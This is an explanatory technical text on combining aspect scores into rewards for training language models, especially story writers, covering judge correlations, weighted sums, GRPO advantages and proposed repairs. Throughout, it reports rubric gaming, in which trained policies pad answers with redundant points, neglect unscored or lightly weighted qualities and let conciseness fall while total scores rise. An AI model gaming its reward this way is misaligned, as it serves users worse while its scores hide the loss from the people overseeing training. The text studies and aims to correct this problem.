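*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest correlations between criteria. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared answers to difficult chat questions with a baseline answer. They scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, with conciseness the main exception. The paper's main text does not specify whether these correlations were calculated from scores for single answers or from averages for whole models. Averages would give higher figures, as they did in HANNA.

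The judge's overall opinion does not fully explain why the criterion scores moved together. If each score simply repeated that opinion, the five scores should predict the overall verdict well. But they left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% in DeepSeek-R1's when it graded without reasoning first.

Conciseness also differed from the other criteria in *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), where a Llama 3 judge ranked summaries of computer code. Rankings on accuracy, adequacy and two other criteria correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated at 0.40. Each criterion counts towards the overall ranking, which raises all five correlations. For fiction, *SAGE* (2026) reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.68 between a judge's scores for the cultural, emotional and existential depth of stories. The stories included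 literary classics and machine-written work, and such large differences in overall quality would make the scores correlate even if they measured different things.

Scores for different aspects can correlate because of a halo or because a skilled writer tends to do several things well. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two explanations by having 12 LLM judges grade student essays. On 977 Brazilian essays with five official criteria, the average correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the judge, compared with 0.64 for human graders. Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to estimate each essay's quality and each judge's harshness. The correlation between criteria in what the model left unexplained averaged 0.26 across the judges.

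Human raters showed the same pattern more strongly. On one set of American essays, the median judge had a leftover correlation of 0.19, while the two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison suggested the opposite, but it used different essays for judges and people, so Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. Asking for each criterion in a separate call reduced the median leftover correlation among six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of feedback to students, also found people's ratings more interdependent than a language model's.

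Editing the text would give a more direct answer. One could pad the middle of the lighthouse story with scenes that change nothing, leave the characters unchanged, and check whether the pacing score falls while the character score stays the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies this kind of test to judges. It reports that scoring methods that could not detect the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so agreement with existing labels is not enough to show that a judge measures that quality.

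### Removing the effect of length

Scores can also rise together because they all reward length. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 ratings correlated strongly with its rating for verbosity. Its weights cannot be negative, so the total would favour long answers too. They therefore subtract part of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

r′ = r − λ × verbosity

They choose a separate λ for each rating, so that the corrected rating has a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated chat responses. Four invented stories show the effect on a coherence rating with λ = 0.5:

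| Story | Verbosity | Coherence | Corrected coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The Spearman correlation between coherence and verbosity falls from 0.6 to 0. The Pearson correlation also falls to 0, because λ here equals the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of verbosity (0.025 / 0.05). Story G stays first, but H, the longest, drops from second to third, behind the much shorter E.

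The new order is an improvement if H scored high on coherence only because it was padded. But if H needed the space to connect its events, the correction lowers its score for length that made it more coherent. The formula makes the same correction in both cases. Length can be part of what a score should measure, especially for complexity or elaboration, and correcting for it then removes some of that quality from the score.

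A rating can also depend on length without being correlated with it. Suppose a rating rises with length up to 800 words and falls at the same rate beyond that. Over a set of texts whose lengths are balanced around 800 words, the correlation is zero, so λ is zero and the correction does nothing, but a policy can still raise its rating by writing 800 words whatever the story needs. λ also comes from chat responses, and the link between length and quality may differ in fiction or change as the policy's writing changes during training.

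The correction also creates a new incentive to cut text. With λ = 0.5, lowering the verbosity rating by 0.2 raises corrected coherence by 0.1, as much as a real improvement of 0.1 in coherence would. A policy could therefore gain reward by cutting a scene the story needs, as long as the coherence rating falls by less than 0.1.

### Picking the better story

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models judge whole stories. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 items, each with a prompt, one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models ranked the machine-written candidates. People then checked the rankings when the models broadly agreed, and otherwise ranked the candidates themselves.

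GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, was the most accurate existing system, at 66.3%. The best existing trained reward model, ArmoRM, scored 49.7%, and several others scored below 25%. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better. Xia and colleagues then trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The better version reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the language model it started from.

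Existing reward models were less accurate when the preferred story was written by a person and the rejected ones were machine-written. Xia and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards machine-written text, which would steer a policy trained on these rewards away from the human writing it should learn from. StoryReward did better on these items. About 30,000 of its training pairs compared a human-written story with a language model's altered version and labelled the original as better. Xia and colleagues checked this assumption on only 20 examples. Some of StoryReward's advantage may therefore come from recognising human writing rather than better writing.

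StoryRMB groups its items by the quality that most separated the winning story from the others. GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of the items where that quality was fluency and 63.4% where it was coherence. Both figures measure how often it picked the better story overall, not how accurately it scored fluency or coherence. The grouping also relies on language models' aspect scores, and those scores may contain a halo effect. The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about aspect scores. A reward model that often picks the wrong story must have inaccurate aspect scores, unsuitable weights, or both. But a judge could pick the right story even if its pacing score didn't measure pacing.

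### What correlation does to a sum

The effect on training depends on how closely the scores move together. Suppose a judge gives ten equally weighted scores with the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one can work out how often the story with the higher total has the lower pacing score:

| Correlation between any two scores | Correlation of pacing with the total | Pairs where the higher total has lower pacing |
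|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 26% |
| 0.67 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 0.93 | 0.97 | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.93, the sum is little more than one score counted ten times. Adding an eleventh aspect or adjusting the weights would hardly change which stories training reinforces. The scores would seldom conflict, but that would not be reassuring if they all reflected a general impression of the story. The pacing score could then rise throughout a training run even if the pacing didn't improve, and a developer who watched only the scores would not notice.

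Scores that are less correlated carry more information about a story, but they also allow a gain in one aspect to outweigh a loss in another. At a correlation of 0.4, about a quarter of the stories that win on the total have a lower pacing score than the stories they beat. These figures describe texts written before any training on the scores, and a policy that learns to raise the total may find kinds of story in which the aspects conflict far more often.

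## Why a weighted sum lets one quality pay for another

A policy trained on a weighted sum can write worse characters and still earn more reward if another scored quality improves enough, and the weights determine how much it must improve.

### The exchange rate

The usual reward, a weighted sum divided by the total weight, works for aspect scores as well as for criteria. If two aspects have weights w₁ and w₂, a one-point rise in the first score offsets a fall of w₁/w₂ points in the second. With a weight of 2 on coherence and 1 on pacing, one extra point of coherence makes up for two lost points of pacing. Dividing by the total weight rescales the reward but does not change this exchange rate. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) compares the weights to market prices. If a mine produces two minerals, their prices per kilo determine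 how much of one is worth a kilo of the other.

For criteria that a text either meets or fails, the same rate applies to how often the policy meets them. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so a policy that meets an essential criterion 10 percentage points less often can recover the lost reward by meeting an optional one about 33 points more often.

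Two invented stories show how much depends on the choice of a sum:

| Story | Coherence | Pacing | Character | Sum | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 | 7.0 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 | 3 | 6.5 |

Story B has the higher sum, but story A has the higher minimum and geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores). If these two stories made up a whole GRPO group scored by the sum, B's advantage would be +1 and A's would be −1, so training would reinforce B, including its flat characters.

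That can be reasonable, since some readers would gladly accept thin characters for a gripping plot. But few would accept them at the same rate however thin they became, and a sum keeps the rate fixed. The sum falls by the same amount when the character score drops from 4 to 3 as when it drops from 10 to 9. With the geometric mean, the rate depends on the current scores. Raising B's character score from 3 to 4 would make up for a drop in its coherence from 10 to 7.5, while raising A's character score from 7 to 8 would make up for a drop in its coherence from 7 to only about 6.1. With the minimum, no gain in coherence or pacing can make up for B's low character score.

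Changing the weights changes how many points on one aspect make up for a point lost on another, but high scores on some aspects can still offset a low score on another. If the other two aspects have a weight of 1, any weight above 1.25 on character puts A ahead of B. But at 1.3, a story that scores 3 on character and 10 on each of the other two still beats A, by 23.9 to 23.1.

### Easy criteria and crowded aspects

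The weights in the sum allow a gain in one quality to offset a loss in another. Whether training leads the model to make that exchange depends on how hard the criteria are to meet, how many criteria each aspect has, how widely the scores vary, and whether the rubric leaves out a quality.

Differences in difficulty matter because a sum adds a fixed amount for each criterion met, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example. Sending a patient to the right level of care may add the same reward as a reminder to drink water, but the first takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't reliably do, and the second is very easy to produce. Maximising expected reward doesn't favour the harder one. The paper presents this as an argument about the reward and does not claim to prove where training will end up.

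GRPO adds to the effect because it learns by comparing responses within a group. Suppose a story rubric gives equal weight to mentioning the weather and to an ending that follows from what the characters did. The policy mentions the weather in half its stories and writes such an ending in 2% of them. In a group of eight stories, the weather scores will differ more than 99% of the time. The ending scores will differ only about 15% of the time, because in most groups no story meets that criterion. Training therefore gets far more chances to reinforce mentioning the weather.

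This alone would only delay the better endings. Once every story mentions the weather, that criterion no longer separates them, and the ending accounts for more of the remaining difference in their scores. The harder quality gets worse only if the easy material interferes with it, for example by taking up the available length or burying an important passage. A criterion against padding would help, but rubrics often lack one.

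The number of criteria matters because each aspect's influence is the sum of its criteria's weights. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, make this explicit by sorting the criteria into aspects and rewriting the usual reward as

r = Σ (W_d / W) r_d

where r_d is the weighted share of aspect d's criteria that the text meets, W_d is the total weight of those criteria, and W is the total weight of the whole rubric. Take ten equally weighted criteria, of which five concern coherence, four pacing and one character. Full marks for pacing then earn 0.4 and full marks for character earn 0.1. A story can fail completely on character and recover the loss by meeting one more criterion for pacing.

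A rubric can give a quality more weight than its writer intended. Pacing is easy to break into small checks, such as whether each scene changes something, but what makes a character convincing is harder to break down. Splitting one check into three overlapping ones also triples its weight. In rubrics for chat, Xia, Xu and Shi found that the aspects whose scores rose during training carried much more weight than those that stalled or fell. This is consistent with the model trading lightly weighted qualities for heavily weighted ones, though the heavily weighted aspects may also have been easier to improve. Each rubric covered only two to five of their aspects, so the rate at which one quality offsets another also changes from prompt to prompt.

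### Scores that vary more than others

Equal weights and equal numbers of criteria still do not give two aspects equal influence. GRPO compares stories within a group, so an aspect on which the stories differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they are similar. Here are four stories with equal weights on pacing and character:

| Pacing | Character | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
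| 9 | 5 | 14 | +1.34 |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | −1.34 |

Each step up the table gains two points for pacing and loses one for character, so the sum rises. The story with the worst characters therefore gets the largest positive advantage, and the one with the best characters gets the largest negative advantage. Training on this group pushes the character score down even though character has the same weight as pacing.

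Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula for this effect. The correlation between aspect i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the aspect's scores, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the aspect's covariances with all the others. If two rewards are unrelated and their standard deviations are 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Training mostly follows the second and barely notices the first.

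Training therefore neglects an unrelated aspect but doesn't push its score down. It pushes a score down only if Xᵢ is negative and larger in size than σᵢ². In the table, character has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance with pacing of −2.5, so character's correlation with the advantage is −1. With only two aspects, and pacing scores that have twice the standard deviation of character scores, training favours worse characters only if the two correlate below −0.5. Most measured story and essay scores correlate positively, so a group like the one in the table should be uncommon at the start of training.

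Random noise can also spread scores widely, even without real differences between texts. Ichihara and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 possible actions and three rewards that broadly agreed about which actions were good but had very different amounts of random noise. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. In the same way, erratic scores for pacing could influence training more than consistent scores for character.

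To fix this, they standardise each reward within the group before adding, so that every aspect has the same spread. In one translation experiment, a model trained on the plain sum raised its score for readable Japanese until it stopped writing Japanese at all, and standardising prevented this. Xia, Xu and Shi standardise whole aspects and weight them equally, which also cancels the effect of having more criteria.

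For the four stories above, standardising gives pacing advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and character advantages of the same size but opposite sign. They cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the group. This avoids teaching it to write worse characters, but doesn't teach it to write better ones. Standardising also enlarges small chance differences on an aspect where the stories are equally good. With three or more aspects, training can still make one of them worse. If character correlates at −0.6 with both coherence and pacing, the numerator of the formula becomes 1 − 0.6 − 0.6, or −0.2, and the advantage still favours worse characters.

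### Qualities that nobody scores

If no criterion covers humour, its weight is zero, and a policy can give up any amount of humour for the smallest gain on another criterion. Economists found the same problem in pay schemes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression to drill the basic skills in the tests. Factory workers paid by the piece have a similar reason to produce more at lower quality, or to neglect the machines they share.

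In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees imperfect measures of some of them and pays a wage that rises in proportion to those measures. The model's results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that all effort comes from a single pool, so extra attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. The second is that people do some work without any bonus, because they enjoy working up to a point.

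Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a home. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worth nothing to the owner. The best proportional contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would lead the builder to focus only on the schedule. With a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide a normal day's effort however the owner asks.

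Less extreme cases depend on how much the two tasks compete. When one task has no measure at all, the best bonus on the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of teaching pupils to think, which is worth 8 an hour. The result is 3 − ½ × 8 = −1, so a bonus for test scores does harm. If the two kinds of teaching support each other instead, the fraction is negative and the case for the bonus is stronger than it would be for basic skills alone.

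Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that their theory can help explain why publications may pay freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage. A language model has no wage and doesn't tire, so the comparison with training is loose. The length of the text is the nearest thing to a single pool of effort, since a paragraph about plot often takes the place of one about character. Training has no real counterpart to a fixed wage, because a policy without a reward doesn't learn. The closest a developer can come is to train less hard on the measured qualities when an important one has no reliable score.

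*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a similar idea with a machine that pursues an incomplete goal. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off whenever any of them rises. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a resource constraint prevents all of them from rising without limit. The machine's proxy goal increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

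Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest value. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, which would increase the proxy. They acknowledge that this may not be a bad outcome if the ignored attributes have a tolerable minimum. The loss can become arbitrarily large only if an ignored attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. The typical example of the second condition is diminishing returns on every attribute.

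Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is their sum, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Three states that use up the whole budget show what happens, taking zero as the lowest value:

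| Each scored attribute | Each ignored attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout training, while true utility rises and then falls. At first the scored attributes are low, so raising them uses little of the budget and lowers the unscored ones only slightly. Near the end, small gains in the scored attributes use up all that remains of the unscored ones. A developer who checked the model early in training would see a real improvement.

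Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a proxy can be designed to produce early gains of this kind. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, and the machine doesn't waste resources, then a small enough increase in the proxy leaves the person better off. The proxy has to change as the world does, because different attributes become the most valuable.

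Story writing only partly matches these assumptions. The theorem about unlimited loss does not apply literally, because there is a limit to how bad a neglected quality can get. Training also stops long before any final state, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages the most extreme states. The most doubtful assumption is that every attribute competes for one resource, since a single scene can both advance the plot and reveal a character. Even a complete list of qualities would not guarantee a good result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* assumes that the proxy's only flaw is leaving attributes out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which some of them still lead to catastrophic results.

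### Whether a weighted sum can reward balance

A common objection to fixed weights is that they cannot reach some balanced solutions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that a sum with fixed weights "provably" misses part of the Pareto front, which is the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every quality and better on one.

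Suppose a policy can write only three kinds of story, scoring (9, 3), (3, 9) and (5.5, 5.5) on coherence and character. All three are on the Pareto front, since none scores higher than another on both qualities. With a weight of w on coherence and 1 − w on character, their rewards are 3 + 6w, 9 − 6w and 5.5. At equal weights, the two lopsided stories get 6 and the balanced one gets 5.5. Raising w increases the first story's reward, and lowering w increases the second's, so no choice of weights gives the balanced story the highest reward.

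The balanced story loses because it lies below the straight line between the other two. If it had scored (6.5, 6.5), it would have won with any weight on coherence between about 0.42 and 0.58. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that when the whole front bends inwards like this, only its extreme points can win. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises the same objection for language models trained on existing data.

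The objection holds for single texts but not for a policy that samples its words at random, because the policy can write (9, 3) half the time and (3, 9) the other half. Its average is then (6, 6), which beats (5.5, 5.5) on both qualities. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If policies may choose at random, the averages they can achieve form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set has no inward bends, so every Pareto-optimal average has the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights. If each policy must always make the same choice in the same situation, a weighted sum may miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones.

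So Lu and colleagues claim too much about the averages that a randomly sampling policy could achieve. They argue that the relation between a network's parameters and its rewards is not convex, which is a fair point about what training finds in practice. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that for networks that learn several tasks at once, weighted sums cannot in general reach every Pareto-optimal result, even with only two linear layers. Lu and colleagues also report better results when the weights change during training, but this does not show that inward bends were the obstacle. Fixed weights also keep effort on objectives that have already levelled off, a second problem that Lu and colleagues describe themselves, and changing the weights can help just by moving that effort elsewhere.

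For stories, the more serious difficulty is that an average of (6, 6) may not be what anyone wants. Every story in the mixture is lopsided:

| What the policy writes | Average scores | Lower of the two averages | Average of each story's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (5.5, 5.5) | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Half (9, 3) and half (3, 9) | (6, 6) | 6 | 3 |

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether one averages each quality's scores across stories and then combines the averages, or combines the scores for each story and then averages the results. With the minimum, or any other rule that is not a weighted sum, the order can reverse the ranking of two policies. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that multiplies two rewards. A policy that gets (3, 0) half the time and (0, 3) the other half scores 2.25 if one multiplies the averages and 0 if one multiplies the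 rewards for each outcome and then averages. A policy that always gets (1, 1) scores 1 either way, so it ranks lower by the first method and higher by the second.

They recommend averaging first when the same person uses a policy many times and the results add up, and scoring each outcome otherwise. A patient goes through a treatment once, and if it fails, its good average across patients doesn't help them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) likewise recommends scoring each outcome in critical uses such as cancer detection. Stories are less critical, but most readers are in the patient's position. Someone who reads a coherent story with lifeless characters gains nothing from the vivid, incoherent one that another reader received.

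A developer who wants balance within each text therefore has to build it into the reward for each text. If each story's reward is the lower of its two scores, the three kinds of story get 3, 3 and 5.5, so the balanced kind scores highest. But taking the minimum of the average scores over a batch would favour the mixture again. Monitoring only average scores would also miss the imbalance, because both qualities would average 6.

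The sum doesn't even guarantee balance on average. At equal weights, a policy that writes only (9, 3) texts gets a reward of 6, the same as the even mixture and every mixture in between. Qiu and colleagues point out that a weighted sum gives no basis for choosing among tied policies. If the weight on coherence rises to 0.51, the policy with the highest reward writes only (9, 3) texts.

### When nothing has to fall

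A trade-off is not inevitable, because two qualities can improve together. Giving a character clear motives, for example, can also make the plot more coherent. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of tasks that support each other, where rewarding one helps the other even if nobody scores it. In Hu, Cheng and colleagues' photo-album experiment, all three scores rose along with the sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more recent case. Two judges who saw no rubric compared texts from a model trained on a weighted sum of writing criteria with texts from the untrained model. One judge favoured the untrained model in 0% of the comparisons and the other in 1.4%, although both had found that the same method made medical answers worse. Because the judges gave overall preferences, one quality of the writing could still have declined.

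A policy may also be far from the limit of what it can do. If it writes stories that score (5, 5) and could learn to write ones that score (8, 8), it can improve both qualities for a long time before raising one score requires lowering the other. The resource constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not limit the policy until then.

Even when both qualities could improve together, training can trade one for the other, because GRPO learns only from the stories that the policy produces. In the group with scores from (9, 5) to (3, 8), better stories may well have been possible, but the policy produced none for GRPO to reinforce. Adding a fifth story with scores of (8, 8) would give that story the largest advantage, since its sum is 16, and would raise the correlation between character and advantage from −1 to −0.08.

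## When a scored quality falls as the total rises

Xia, Xu and Shi examined training runs to see whether a policy gives up one scored quality for others. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 600 steps in each of three domains: general chat, science and medicine. Each domain had 6,400 prompts, each with its own rubric, from RubricHub, a public collection. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, GPT-4.1 mini marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met.

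The criteria were too specific and too scattered to track individually, so Xia, Xu and Shi had GPT-5.4 assign each to a single aspect. For chat they used five aspects: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. They then tracked each aspect's score through training.

### Falling conciseness in chat

In the chat run, the total score kept rising, but results on Arena-Hard, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose at first and then fell. The communication-style score stagnated. Xia, Xu and Shi read training samples to find out why and saw answers that listed irrelevant or redundant points. These answers met more criteria but were harder to read. When they looked separately at the criteria about conciseness, they found that those scores had fallen steadily.

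The conciseness criteria carry about a third of the weight in communication style. If the overall communication style score stayed level while conciseness fell, the scores for the other criteria must have risen. A 10-point fall in conciseness would need a rise of about 5 points in the rest. Some of the compensation therefore took place within a single aspect, where the aspect's score doesn't show it.

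Xia, Xu and Shi chose to examine conciseness after seeing which samples did badly, so the result is less surprising than if they had predicted it. The judge also marked all of a prompt's criteria in one call, so its verdicts may have influenced each other. But the answers also got longer, which fits the same account and does not depend on a judge. Their average length on Arena-Hard rose from 3,744 at step 400 to 5,180 at step 600.

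In other training runs, some qualities were neglected but did not clearly fall. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on sums with fixed weights. They grouped the criteria by how well the untrained model had done on them. In the largest model's chat run, the average score out of ten rose from 2.74 to 4.27 on hard criteria, from 7.69 to 7.98 on medium ones, and from 9.32 to 9.46 on easy ones. Some of the rise on hard criteria may be regression to the mean, because they were chosen for their low initial scores. Grouping by difficulty can also hide a fall in a single quality. The average response length in that run grew about fivefold, from 681 to 3,473, and the paper has no separate score for conciseness.

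### What a whitened score measures

Aspect scores tend to rise and fall together, so Xia, Xu and Shi also removed the overlap between them, using a method called Cholesky whitening. Whitening turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones that all have a variance of 1. There are infinitely many ways to do this, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*. The Cholesky version takes the aspects in a fixed order:

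1. Standardise the scores on the first aspect.
2. Use them to predict the next aspect with a linear regression, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.
3. Divide the difference by its standard deviation. The result is the aspect's residual.
4. Repeat for each later aspect, predicting it from all the earlier ones.

Suppose instruction following and communication style are already standardised and have a correlation of 0.6. The predicted style score is then 0.6 times the instruction score, and the differences have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8. Here are invented scores from two points in training:

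| | Instruction following | Style | Predicted style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| Late | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −1.00 |

The style score hasn't changed, but its residual has fallen because instruction following improved. The residual is the style score minus the score predicted from the other aspects. As long as the prediction rule stays the same, a rise in the aspects that predict style raises the predicted score, so the residual falls if the style score stays flat.

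In the chat run, the residuals for communication style and factual reliability both fell, but this doesn't show that the answers became less accurate. The conciseness scores are more direct evidence of a loss, because each is the share of criteria met.

Changing the order of the aspects could also change which residuals fall. Only the last whitened aspect keeps just the information unique to it, although Xia, Xu and Shi write that they all do. Each of the others still overlaps with the aspects that come after it. When the new scores should stay as close as possible to the originals, Kessy and colleagues recommend another version of whitening, which does not depend on the order.

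### Giving every aspect the same spread

The repair that Xia, Xu and Shi propose, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, changes how GRPO computes the advantage. Let r(i, d) be the score of response i on aspect d, and let μ(d) and σ(d) be the mean and standard deviation of that aspect's scores within the group. The method has three steps:

1. Standardise each aspect: A(i, d) = (r(i, d) − μ(d)) / σ(d).
2. Average A(i, d) with equal weights over the aspects that the prompt's rubric covers.
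3. Standardise these averages within the group, which gives the advantage.

In the earlier group of four stories, the standardised scores cancel, so the pressure against character vanishes. Adding the story that scored 8 on both aspects shows what happens when the group contains something better to reinforce:

| Pacing | Character | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
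| 9 | 5 | +0.46 | −0.38 |
| 7 | 6 | −0.12 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 7 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.28 | −0.62 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.63 | +1.99 |

When the reward is the sum, training still reinforces the story with the weakest characters. After the repair, it reinforces only the story that scores well on both qualities, and the correlation between character score and advantage rises from −0.08 to 0.44.

### Where the method came from

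Xia, Xu and Shi adapted the repair from a method by researchers at NVIDIA, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *GDPO*. Ichihara and colleagues had already standardised each reward separately in 2025. Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned that GRPO discards information. Suppose the policy writes two answers, there are two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second answer passes one or both. Standardising each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 if the second answer passes one and ±1.41 if it passes both.

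GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which preserves this difference. Xia, Xu and Shi instead rescale them within each group, which removes it again.

Standardising each score separately can also distinguish responses that have the same total. If the scores are summed first, stories that score (9, 4) and (5, 8) always get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, shows that standardising first generally gives them different advantages. But it doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where two pass only the first reward and the third passes only the second. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but the two sets of standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, as in the four-story group.

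Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tasks with checkable answers. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools. Over five runs, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

Their mathematics experiment shows a trade between two scored qualities more plainly, because an answer key decides what is correct. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. With both methods, the model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, and correctness fell in the meantime. It later recovered further with GDPO, while with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The final accuracies on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, were:

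| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO reduced the loss but did not prevent it. Some of the loss may result from keeping to the length limit, which the untrained models exceeded on 71% to 92% of these problems and the models trained with GDPO exceeded on at most 6.5%. On easier tests, the methods differed less, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

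Changing the weights did little to protect correctness. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit about as often as before. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference on AIME. A policy can learn the easier reward first even when the rewards are standardised.

The method has also failed in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) includes logs of four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that gave correctness priority. The book attributes this to treating every reward alike, which diluted the signal for correct answers. However, one attempt crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the method itself may not have caused every failure.

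### Results with rubrics

Xia, Xu and Shi compared their repair with the plain sum and with dropping 30% or 50% of the criteria at random from each reward. Their main measure is the average score over the checkpoints from step 400 to step 600, when rubric gaming usually appears:

| Test | Untrained | Plain sum | Random dropping (better of the two rates) | Standardised aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
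| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 81.76 | 83.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.54 | 55.68 |

The gain over random dropping almost disappears in medicine. Xia, Xu and Shi point out that weight was already spread most evenly across aspects in the medical rubrics, which left less imbalance to correct. This fits their explanation, but three domains are too few to establish it.

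The total rubric score rose almost identically with the plain sum and with the repair, so slower learning does not explain the gains. A developer who watched only that score could not have told the two runs apart. Residuals that had fallen under the plain sum fell less with the repair, and those that had risen rose less.

The repair slowed the loss of conciseness but did not remove the pressure towards longer answers. From step 400 on, answers were shorter than with the plain sum at every checkpoint, by 13% at step 600. But between steps 400 and 600 their average length still grew by 37%, from 3,279 to 4,496, compared with 38% with the plain sum.

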